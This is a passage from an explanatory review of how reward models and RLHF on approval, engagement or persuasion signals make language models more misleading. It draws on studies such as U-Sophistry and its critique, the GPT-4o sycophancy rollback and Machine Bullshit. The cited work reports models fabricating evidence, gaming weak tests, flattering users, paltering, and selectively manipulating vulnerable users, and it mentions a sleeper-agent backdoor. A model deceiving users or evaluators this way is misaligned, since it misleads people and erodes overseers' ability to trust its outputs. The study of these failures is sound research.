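The 30–40% figure also calls for some caution. The two instructions probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so some of the gap may reflect a higher score for encouraging language. A few of the prompts also contain no false belief. In one of three that the researchers drew at random, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

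### Length as an early case

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) give an unusually complete example of amplification in *A Long Way to Go*, though the trait they studied was answer length and their models are now old. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference data: human judgements of long answers to questions, upvotes on technical answers, and synthetic preferences about conversations.

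In all three datasets, the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the longer one. Yet the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. After PPO, the average answer in the question-answering data grew from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain came from length by comparing answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained in the question-answering data, compared with 27% for conversations and 53% for technical answers. Features other than length therefore accounted for a larger share of the gain in technical answers than in the other two.

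They then replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. On question answering, the resulting model beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO. On conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were OpenAI models, which may have favoured longer answers themselves. That bias can't fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers also produced longer answers but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons.

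The study also provides a rough check on the role of optimization pressure. Singhal and colleagues use λ for the weight on the KL penalty, so their standard setting of 0.04 corresponds to a pressure of 25 in the notation used here. When they tripled this weight, reducing the pressure to about 8, question-answering responses averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, as the theory would predict. But response lengths for the other two datasets barely changed.

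### What newer reward models score highly

Developers have since tried to remove length bias, with mixed results. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four were recent models near the top of a standard leaderboard, and the fifth was an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. The table gives four of their measurements. The hedging figures are simple averages over four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning.

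| Reward model | Correct answer beats wrong one | Same, with a long correct answer | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one | Agrees with user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 50% | 84% | 40% | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79% | 68% | 28% | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 85% | 71% | 53% | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81% | 56% | 52% | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75% | 68% | 46% | 31% |

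The two length columns come from school mathematics problems. The wrong answers and the ordinary correct answers were about the same length, while the long correct answers had nearly three times as many words. The older model did no better than chance with the ordinary correct answers but improved with the long ones. All four newer models did worse with the long ones, often scoring a concise wrong solution above a detailed correct one. Their developers had selected training data to discourage long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Removing one bias from the labels can create another that also leads to false answers.

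To measure the effect of hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the answer. When they hedged the correct answer, the reward models chose it over a wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Scoring a plain correct answer above a hedged one is reasonable, but the three Skywork models also scored plain wrong answers above hedged ones. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the plain version in only 2–6% of cases.

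The hedging column is the closest measured counterpart to the two-answer example. Depending on the reward model, an unhedged wrong answer scored higher than a hedged correct one on 47% to 72% of questions. These are percentages of questions, whereas the example's 60% is a percentage of raters comparing answers to one question, so they don't measure the size of the reward gap. They do suggest that even reward models that perform well on standard tests commonly score unhedged wrong answers above hedged correct ones.

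To test for agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that each reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models gave that answer the higher score 24% to 63% of the time. The AllenAI model favored almost every correct suggestion and 58% of wrong ones. A model trained against it could therefore learn to follow the user even on questions the reward model otherwise gets right.

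Reward models can also favor answers that state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of existing answers, giving one copy of an answer a number from 7 to 10 and another copy a number from 0 to 3. The reward models they examined consistently scored the copy with the higher number above the other, whether the original answer was good or bad. When the worse of two answers had the high number and the better one had the low number, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without the numbers.

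Since the two copies were otherwise identical, the difference in score must come from the confidence line. Preference data rarely contain such numbers, so raters had little chance to reward them directly. The reward models probably extended a pattern in the data to a kind of text that few raters, if any, had judged. Better raters might not remove this kind of bias unless someone also collects comparisons that cover it.

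Leng and colleagues found a matching change in trained models. They asked two models to rate their confidence in answers to common-sense questions from 0 to 10. The SFT versions used a wide range of numbers, while the versions trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones. Some of this extra confidence may have been justified. When Leng and colleagues trained their own Llama model with PPO and had it answer directly, its accuracy on these questions rose from 72% to 76%, and the mismatch between its confidence and accuracy shrank on four of six tests. For a Mistral model, the mismatch grew on most of the tests.

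Fein and colleagues did not train any models against their five reward models, so they cannot say how much of each bias would pass into a model's answers. The base model, the training algorithm and the choice of prompts could all weaken or strengthen the effect.

### Limits of the theory

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and their random errors can go in either direction. At the exact optimum, with a reward gap of 0.405 and the λ of 25 that Singhal and colleagues used, the two-answer model would give the true answer only about once in 10,000 replies. Training usually stops well before that point, so the formula predicts the direction of a trait's change better than its size.

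Values of λ are also hard to compare across studies, because reward models score on different scales and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ. The shares at λ = 5 or λ = 10 in the example therefore don't correspond to any particular commercial model.

Some reward errors may do no harm. Policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO, sample answers and raise the probability of those that score above the model's current average. How quickly an answer's probability changes depends on how common the answer already is. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed this relationship mathematically for a simplified model with one prompt and a fixed list of answers.

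They identify two kinds of harmless error. If a bad answer's score is too high but still below average, training will usually make that answer rarer. If an answer is very rare to begin with, a wrong score for it has little influence on training, much as p(1 − p) limits amplification in Shapira and colleagues' theory.

Other errors can speed up learning. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the mediocre answer starts out much more common than the best one, training on accurate rewards makes the model give mostly the mediocre answer for a long time. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre answer −1, the model moves directly towards the best one.

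This could apply to hedging. A vague true answer is mediocre if the model can also give a clear true one, so a reward model that underrates vague answers might help. But if the model's only confident answer is false, as in the two-answer example, underrating the hedge pushes the model towards the falsehood. The bias may therefore improve answers on subjects where the model is reliable and damage them on other subjects.

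Shang and colleagues' analysis also shows that a false answer can slow training even if the best true answer scores higher, a risk that may not be apparent from the formula for the exact optimum. This can happen if the false answer scores above the average and starts out more common than the best answer. For example, a model could keep giving the equal-time explanation of lift for much of its training, even though its reward model ranks the deflection explanation first.

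The researchers found similar stalling in a real language model. They trained a small Qwen model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb, and checked its responses with a program. When one instruction was much easier for the model, giving half the reward for following just one could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding it only when it followed both sometimes taught it both. In other cases partial rewards worked better, so the result depends on the task.

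Their evidence on learned reward models is less conclusive. They trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and looked for a measure that would predict which reward model produced the most improvement. Ignoring errors that are probably harmless under the theory usually gave better predictions than counting every error equally, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

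These main experiments used the score of a reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality. ArmoRM is one of the reward models that Leng and colleagues found to score high stated confidence above low. Shang and colleagues saw similar trends with a different reward model and with a GPT model as the judge, but neither directly checks factual accuracy. If the judge shares the bias, an error that looks harmless by these measures could still make false answers more common.

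## Does RLHF teach models to convince people of wrong answers?

Reward models often score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one, but this doesn't show that people will believe what a model writes after training against such scores. The main experiment to test this found that people accepted many more wrong answers after RLHF, although the models had barely improved at their tasks. A later re-examination found that, in the reading half of the experiment, the reward models never saw the text that the questions were about, and the model in training saw too little of it to answer most of the questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training with a judge that can't check the facts than about RLHF in general.

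### Two tasks and three rewards

Earlier researchers who produced misleading models usually did so on purpose, by prompting a model to deceive, training it on malicious examples or giving it a reward that was easy to exploit. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues studied whether models learn to mislead when nobody intends it. They call this "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended".

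Their first task used QuALITY, a reading test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established which answer was correct. The second task used APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

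The researchers started from a Llama 2 model for reading and a DeepSeek model for programming, each with about 7 billion parameters. After SFT, they trained both with PPO. They made two versions of the reading model, each using a different reward model. One reward model was trained on about 8,500 human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other on about 39,000 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena.

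For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to imitate them. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the rule gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The rule's rewards correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Whether a program was actually correct correlated less closely with evaluators' verdicts (0.49).

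Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge answers from before and after RLHF, using 250 questions from each dataset. They hired 35 native English speakers for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. They hired 10 students with Python experience for the programming task, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They had already dismissed applicants who did badly or carelessly in a trial round. They paid more for correct verdicts, did not reveal which model had written an answer, and never showed anyone the same question twice.

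### How people's judgements changed

Evaluators stated how confident they were that an answer was correct, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. The table shows how the evaluators' verdicts changed. To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often evaluators approved wrong answers using only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval of all answers | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
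|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on QuALITY verdicts | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but a developer who relied on these evaluators would have seen steady progress. In the first setting, evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF than they would have by guessing at random.

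The figures for that setting also suggest that RLHF made evaluators worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If about half the answers were wrong, a rise of 24.1 points in the acceptance of wrong answers should by itself have raised overall approval by about 12 points. Approval rose by only 6.0, so evaluators probably also accepted fewer of the correct answers.

After RLHF, error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the first reading setting, 76% in the second and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced this result. The increases were statistically significant in all three settings, though only just in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators. People put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds against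 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

After RLHF, readers also declared a wrong answer correct with 100% confidence more often. Programmers who approved wrong programs chose 75% more often, perhaps because they knew how hard the problems were. Wen and colleagues advise caution with these numbers, because their payment scheme discouraged people from answering "unsure".

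### What made wrong answers harder to catch

In the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the invented evidence supported the chosen answer better and the arguments were more consistent. In one case, the trained model made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

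The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. This is harder to catch than invented evidence because a reader who looks up the fragment will find it. The reader has to know the rest of the passage to see that it supports a different answer, and three minutes isn't long enough to read 5,000 tokens carefully.

Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, some passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators found the code hard to follow and had to rely on testing it. On one problem that both versions of the model got wrong, the later program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one, but it passed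 every test the evaluator tried.

These errors became entrenched in the sense that they were harder to detect. They were about as frequent as before, but more of them got past people who were trying to find them. The researchers point out that such errors could also fool developers, who often spot-check a few answers to see whether a model has really improved.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors automatically with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether its program is flawed. The method had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a "sleeper agent", a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the model trained with RLHF, it did little better than chance. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had learned to switch between sound and flawed code, which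 could leave a clear internal signal. A model that can't solve a problem may have no internal signal that its program is wrong.

### Training on correctness instead

To see whether the reward was responsible, the researchers repeated the training with a reward that depended only on correctness. The model earned it only by choosing the right answer in the reading task or passing all the tests in the programming task. People then evaluated answers to 160 of the original questions.

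Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than in the main experiment. In the reading task, training did not reward the model for improving its arguments. These were generally unconvincing, which led many evaluators to choose "unsure". In programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

This control suggests that the misleading answers resulted from the original rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself, but it does not show which feature of those rewards caused them. The rewards came from imperfect human judgements or a rule that imitated them, and in the reading task they also had a more basic defect.

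### The missing text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally meant to extend the experiment to feedback from AI systems. When they ran the published code, the models they trained gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original researchers' released SFT model already chose B 88.5% of the time. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll investigated the cause and published their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), an article in ICLR's blog-post track.

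The first problem is that the reward models did not receive the story during PPO. They received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they had no way to check whether a quotation was real. A reward model in this position can only score how plausible an argument sounds, or how much it resembles arguments that accompanied correct answers in its training data.

The second problem is that the model in training received only the beginning of each story. The code set a length limit of 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can handle 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o both the full and the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o is only a rough judge of this, but with the full stories it picked the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

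A short calculation shows how little the model could have improved. Suppose it answers every question that the shortened text settles and guesses between two options on the rest. With 12–14% of questions settled, its accuracy would be

```
0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 56%   to   0.14 + 0.86 × 0.5 = 57%
```

The model might do a little better by picking up clues from the wording of the options. But it started at about 52% accuracy, which was almost certain to stay flat, so training could reward little besides better arguments.

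Chandna and colleagues regard both problems as major bugs and argue that they bias the result toward the paper's hypothesis. They also say the paper never mentions either problem, which is not quite right about the reward models, because an appendix lists the inputs of the task-specific one and the passage is not among them. But the paper doesn't discuss the omission and describes the training as a standard RLHF pipeline, so few readers would have guessed that this model scored answers to a reading test without seeing the passage.

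The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that the flaws were intrinsic to the design, because people who evaluate answers also work with limited information. The original study's first author pointed out that the human judges in an earlier study also had incomplete information. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information for deciding whether an argument was correct.

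The original researchers' defence of using a limited judge is reasonable, because hurried raters can't check everything either. But the study's own evaluators could at least search the passage for a quotation, while the reward models could not check any quotations. The defence is weaker for the model in training, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a story would normally let it read the story.

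### Repeating one setting with the full text

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. With roughly the original setup, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the learned reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. They next gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 to handle the longer text. They also wrote new prompts and had the model reason before it answered, instead of giving its answer first as in the original.

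Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The accuracy curve from training starts lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%. The model also stopped giving the same letter every time. The learned reward and true quality rose together, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

This is good evidence that the original setup prevented the model from learning to be right. It is only indirect evidence about whether people would still be misled, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not retrain the models for the task-specific reading reward or for programming. They explain that their computing budget was tight and each run took about three days on eight A100 processors. They justify doing without human evaluators by arguing that a model would have to exploit the reward model before it could mislead people in the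 same way.

That argument is reasonable but leaves a gap. A model that is right 72% of the time is still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured how convincing those errors were. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they were as convincing as the wrong answers in the original experiment. The share of all answers that are wrong and that people nevertheless accept would be

```
before RLHF:  0.51 × 0.467 = 24%
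after RLHF:   0.28 × 0.702 = 20%
```

Even in this pessimistic case, users would accept fewer wrong answers overall. But the remaining errors would each be harder to catch, so RLHF could have improved accuracy while entrenching those errors.

### What happened when the text was missing again

Since Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, they ran one more version to separate their effects. They again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training, but kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts. Accuracy fell back to near chance, which confirms that the missing text had kept it low, but the reward hacking did not return.

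Missing text did not produce reward hacking here, so the original finding must also have depended on something else, such as the older model or the demand for an answer before any reasoning. Chandna and colleagues did not test these two changes separately, but they argue that the finding is fragile either way. The result also contradicts their own statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, although the missing text may have been necessary.

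How much this counts against the original claim depends on what "reward hacking" means. In this version, Chandna and colleagues define it as the learned reward rising while accuracy falls. But accuracy doesn't necessarily fall when the judge can't check facts. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, training changes accuracy only if right and wrong answers tend to earn different rewards. If the reward depends only on how plausible an argument sounds, and wrong arguments sound as plausible as right ones, training makes the arguments more plausible without changing accuracy.

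Wen and colleagues found that people approved more answers although correctness hardly changed. By that standard, near-chance accuracy with increasingly persuasive arguments would still support the hypothesis that RLHF teaches models to convince people of wrong answers. The fall in accuracy from about 52% to about 50% is not important, because it could come simply from the model always answering B, which would be right half the time on a balanced test. Only human evaluators could settle whether the final version's arguments had become more convincing.

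The new prompts also complicate the comparison because they describe an external check that marks quotations as verified if they match the story word for word, and instruct the reward model not to trust unverified ones. If this check stayed in place when the story was missing, the reward model could penalize invented quotations without having the text. The absence of reward hacking might then show that a simple aid for the judge works, which would be more hopeful than a failure to replicate.

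### The programming result

The criticisms are weaker for the programming task, where the reward came from running the model's programs. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, so the model may sometimes have had to guess what a program should do. The experiment's code also limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit encouraged denser programs, which would be harder for evaluators to read whether or not the model had learned to mislead. They did not retrain a model without the limits.

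A length limit could explain some of the unreadable code, but it doesn't easily explain why wrong programs passed the evaluators' own tests. The reward explains that better, because training on two easy tests favours programs that pass easy tests, and people under time pressure write easy tests. This explanation requires only that the evaluators' checks had the same gaps as the reward, not that the model learned anything about human psychology.

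This mechanism is real, but how much it matters in practice depends on whether developers use such weak checks. APPS supplies an average of 34 tests per problem, and a developer who had them would normally use them all, as the researchers did in their control run. The programming result is more relevant to software without a good test suite, where a few quick checks by a person may be the only feedback.

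### What is left of the claim

The reading experiments now support only a conditional version of the original claim that standard RLHF unintentionally makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. In this version, training rewards persuasion when the judge can't check an answer and the model is unlikely to get it right. Even this rests on one research team's human evaluations of two small models. When researchers replaced one of those models with a newer one and changed the prompts, they found no sign of reward hacking.

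The conditional version still matters because people do ask models about things that neither the model nor a hurried rater knows, such as an obscure historical event or a result in a specialist field. The danger is greatest on these questions, which are also the ones where readers most need help. It is smaller on a question about wings, where an accurate answer is more likely to be rewarded because the model has read the correct explanation many times and many raters can look it up.

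Chandna and colleagues consider it clearly true in theory that optimizing for human feedback can reward misleading people, and they say this has happened in production systems. But they object that those cases involved feedback from users, whereas standard RLHF uses feedback from annotators. The distinction is sensible because a developer can give annotators instructions, tools and time, and can check their work. Users rate an answer while trying to get something else done, and may never find out that it was wrong.

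The two reading rewards don't fit this distinction neatly. Chatbot Arena's voters are closer to users than to paid annotators, yet Chandna and colleagues used a reward based on such voters' preferences when accuracy rose to 72%. In that experiment, who supplied the preferences seems to have mattered less than whether the reward model and the model in training had the text.

No one appears to have repeated the human study with these problems fixed. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised both evaluators' satisfaction and the frequency of misleading language, but it used different tasks and is not a replication. A proper replication would give the full text to the model and the reward model, train with each of the original rewards, and ask people to judge the answers under the same time limits. Its main measure would be the share of wrong answers that people accept before and after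 training, regardless of any change in accuracy.

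## What happens when the reward is approval, engagement or persuasion?

The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment were trying to decide whether an answer was right. But many products also collect signals that don't measure accuracy, such as a thumbs-up, a purchase, a vote or a change of opinion. Training on these signals usually makes false claims more common. The measured increase ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 60 points.

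Rewarding approval, engagement or persuasion can increase factual errors for several reasons. A false claim may itself earn more reward than the truth. The reward may favour answers that contain more claims, some of which are false. Or training may change a model's tone and cause extra errors as a side effect.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

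On 29 April, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines this with other signals, for matters such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update also made other changes, including changes to memory and the use of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

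A weighted sum shows how a signal can lose its hold without changing. OpenAI has not published its weights, so these numbers are only an illustration:

```
reward = w₁ · (primary reward) + w₂ · (thumbs reward)
```

Suppose the primary reward scores a correction 0.5 above an agreeable falsehood, while the thumbs reward scores the falsehood 1.0 above the correction. If the two rewards are weighted 0.8 and 0.2, the correction scores 0.2 higher overall, but at 0.6 and 0.4 the falsehood scores 0.1 higher. A model that gave the falsehood 30% of the time before training would, at an optimization pressure of λ = 5, give it 14% of the time under the first weighting and 41% under the second.

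OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users' reactions were positive.

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on much the same information. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If users reward agreement during training, they will probably reward it again during the trial. Only the expert testers noticed the problem, and they had no measurements to counter the favourable statistics.

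Neither post-mortem gives an error rate for the updated model or the one it replaced. OpenAI also calls its account of the causes an early assessment, and does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The episode is good evidence that approval can outweigh other goals in a widely used product, but we can't determine from it how many more false statements users received.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

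Such behaviour would barely change an average over all users. A reviewer reading 20 randomly chosen conversations would have a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user. GPT-4o's sycophancy was much less selective, which may be why OpenAI noticed it within days.

### When a false answer pleases more than a true one

*Machine Bullshit* provides the kind of before-and-after measurement that OpenAI did not publish, though for much smaller models. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for its truth. The researchers tested Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. The trained models came from *RLHS* (2025), a paper by largely the same team. It compares immediate feedback with feedback that evaluators give after seeing a simulated outcome.

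The main test simulated a shop in which a customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as 5G support, but could see only the prices. The assistant had data on the products' features. For the cheapest product, the data listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left it unspecified, with 1,200 scenarios of each kind. Another language model then read the assistant's reply and classified what it claimed. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model told the customer that the product had the feature.

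| What the assistant's table showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three kinds of scenario were equally common, we can calculate how much a customer could trust a "yes" from the assistant. The assistant's information supported 73% of its positive claims before RLHF and only 39% afterwards.

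Immediate customer ratings are the clearest case of a reward that directly favours false content. Customers are pleased to hear that the cheapest product has the feature they want and disappointed to hear that it doesn't. If they rate the conversation immediately, they cannot tell a true "yes" from a false one, so both get higher ratings than an honest "no".

The researchers also asked whether the model still registered the truth. They put the same question to it in multiple-choice form and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is

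```
index = 1 − | correlation between belief and claim |
```

The index runs from 0, where claims follow beliefs exactly, to 1, where they are unrelated. RLHF raised it by about 0.29. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting what it knew, not confused about the products.

That seems plausible, since the assistant still said "yes" more often when the feature was present. But the index cannot show why a model disregards its beliefs. A model that recommended every product in the same words would also score close to 1. The multiple-choice probability is also a model output, and it may not match what the model relies on when it writes a sales reply.

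In the shop, RLHF also made paltering 57.8% more frequent. Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. For example, an assistant might praise an investment fund's past returns and leave out its high risk. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much worse a customer's purchase turned out when the assistant paltered, holding three other kinds of misleading language constant. The estimated loss rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale after RLHF, while the loss from unverified claims stayed about the same (0.58 and 0.53). Ordinary accuracy scores miss this form of entrenchment because each sentence in a paltering answer is true when checked separately.

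The effects were much weaker outside the shop. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, paltering rose by 7.9% and unverified claims by 9.4%, compared with 57.8% and 55.6% in the shop. On political prompts, both rose by about 4%. Pleasing the customer and telling the truth conflict unusually strongly in the shop. Many ordinary questions involve no such conflict, since the correct explanation of how a wing produces lift, for example, will seldom disappoint the person who asked.

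### Sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition in which models had a less obvious reason to lie than the shop assistant had when a feature was missing. They had two models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion parameters, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

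GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas, each of which read two competing messages, gave its thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the models on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict the audience's thoughts. They compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task and had GPT-4o look for falsehoods. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50 percentage points.

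| Task and model | Gain in win rate | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or about three more false posts in every hundred. Llama's posts became more accurate while also winning more often. In the sales task, the increases in misleading pitches were tiny in absolute terms. Qwen produced about four more out of 1,024, which is hardly more than the variation between repeated runs of the GPT-4o check.

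The abstract also pairs results from different models or training methods. It sets Llama's 4.9% gain in votes beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. This mismatch doesn't change the overall conclusion, because disinformation from the same Llama model rose even more, by 26.2%. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain from one training method with a 14.0% rise in deception from the other. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deception by only 5.7%.

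The false claims were too rare to explain much of the gain in sales. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which made them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), about six percentage points above an even split, while misleading pitches increased by only 0.3 percentage points.

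A second experiment supports this reading. El and Zou repeated the training with an audience defined by age, education, income and similar traits instead of short biographies. The models again won more votes, with a larger gain than in the first experiment, but electoral disinformation did not rise on average. Misrepresentation in sales still increased by an average of 18% relative to its starting level.

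El and Zou's examples suggest that false claims may enter along with vivid detail. The original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material, while the trained model's pitch praised its "soft and flexible silicone", which was not in the product description. In a post about a bombing, the original model gave no death toll, while the trained model put it at 80, although the article had reported at least 78. A reward for specific detail could produce both errors even if no one preferred false details to true ones.

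### More claims, and more false ones

A reward can increase the number of false claims in an answer by raising either the number of claims or the share that are false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured both in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 UK adults took part, most of them in a conversation with one of 19 language models that tried to change their mind about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between those who had this conversation and a control group that did not.

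The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on about 56,000 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. They used it as a reward model for best-of-N selection, choosing each reply from at least 12 candidates that another model had written. This favors replies predicted to be persuasive without changing the weights of the model that writes them.

The researchers also tried SFT on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, and compared the August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o, which differed only in their later training. OpenAI withdrew a different update a month after the second release. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

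| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| SFT on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama 405B told to fabricate information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

Selecting for persuasion lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell much more between the two GPT-4o releases, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so we can't attribute the drop to any particular reward. SFT made the Llama models more accurate even though the researchers had chosen the training conversations for persuasiveness. This may be because many of the conversations came from larger models that made fewer mistakes.

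Hackenburg and colleagues traced much of the persuasive effect to the number of factual claims. They gave the models eight strategies, and the most effective was to present many facts and pieces of evidence. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3-point shift in opinion. The reward model also favoured replies with more claims, which added about 1.2 claims per conversation for the Llama models.

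The longer lists of facts were less reliable. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They did not establish why, but a model may use its best-supported points first and then weaker ones.

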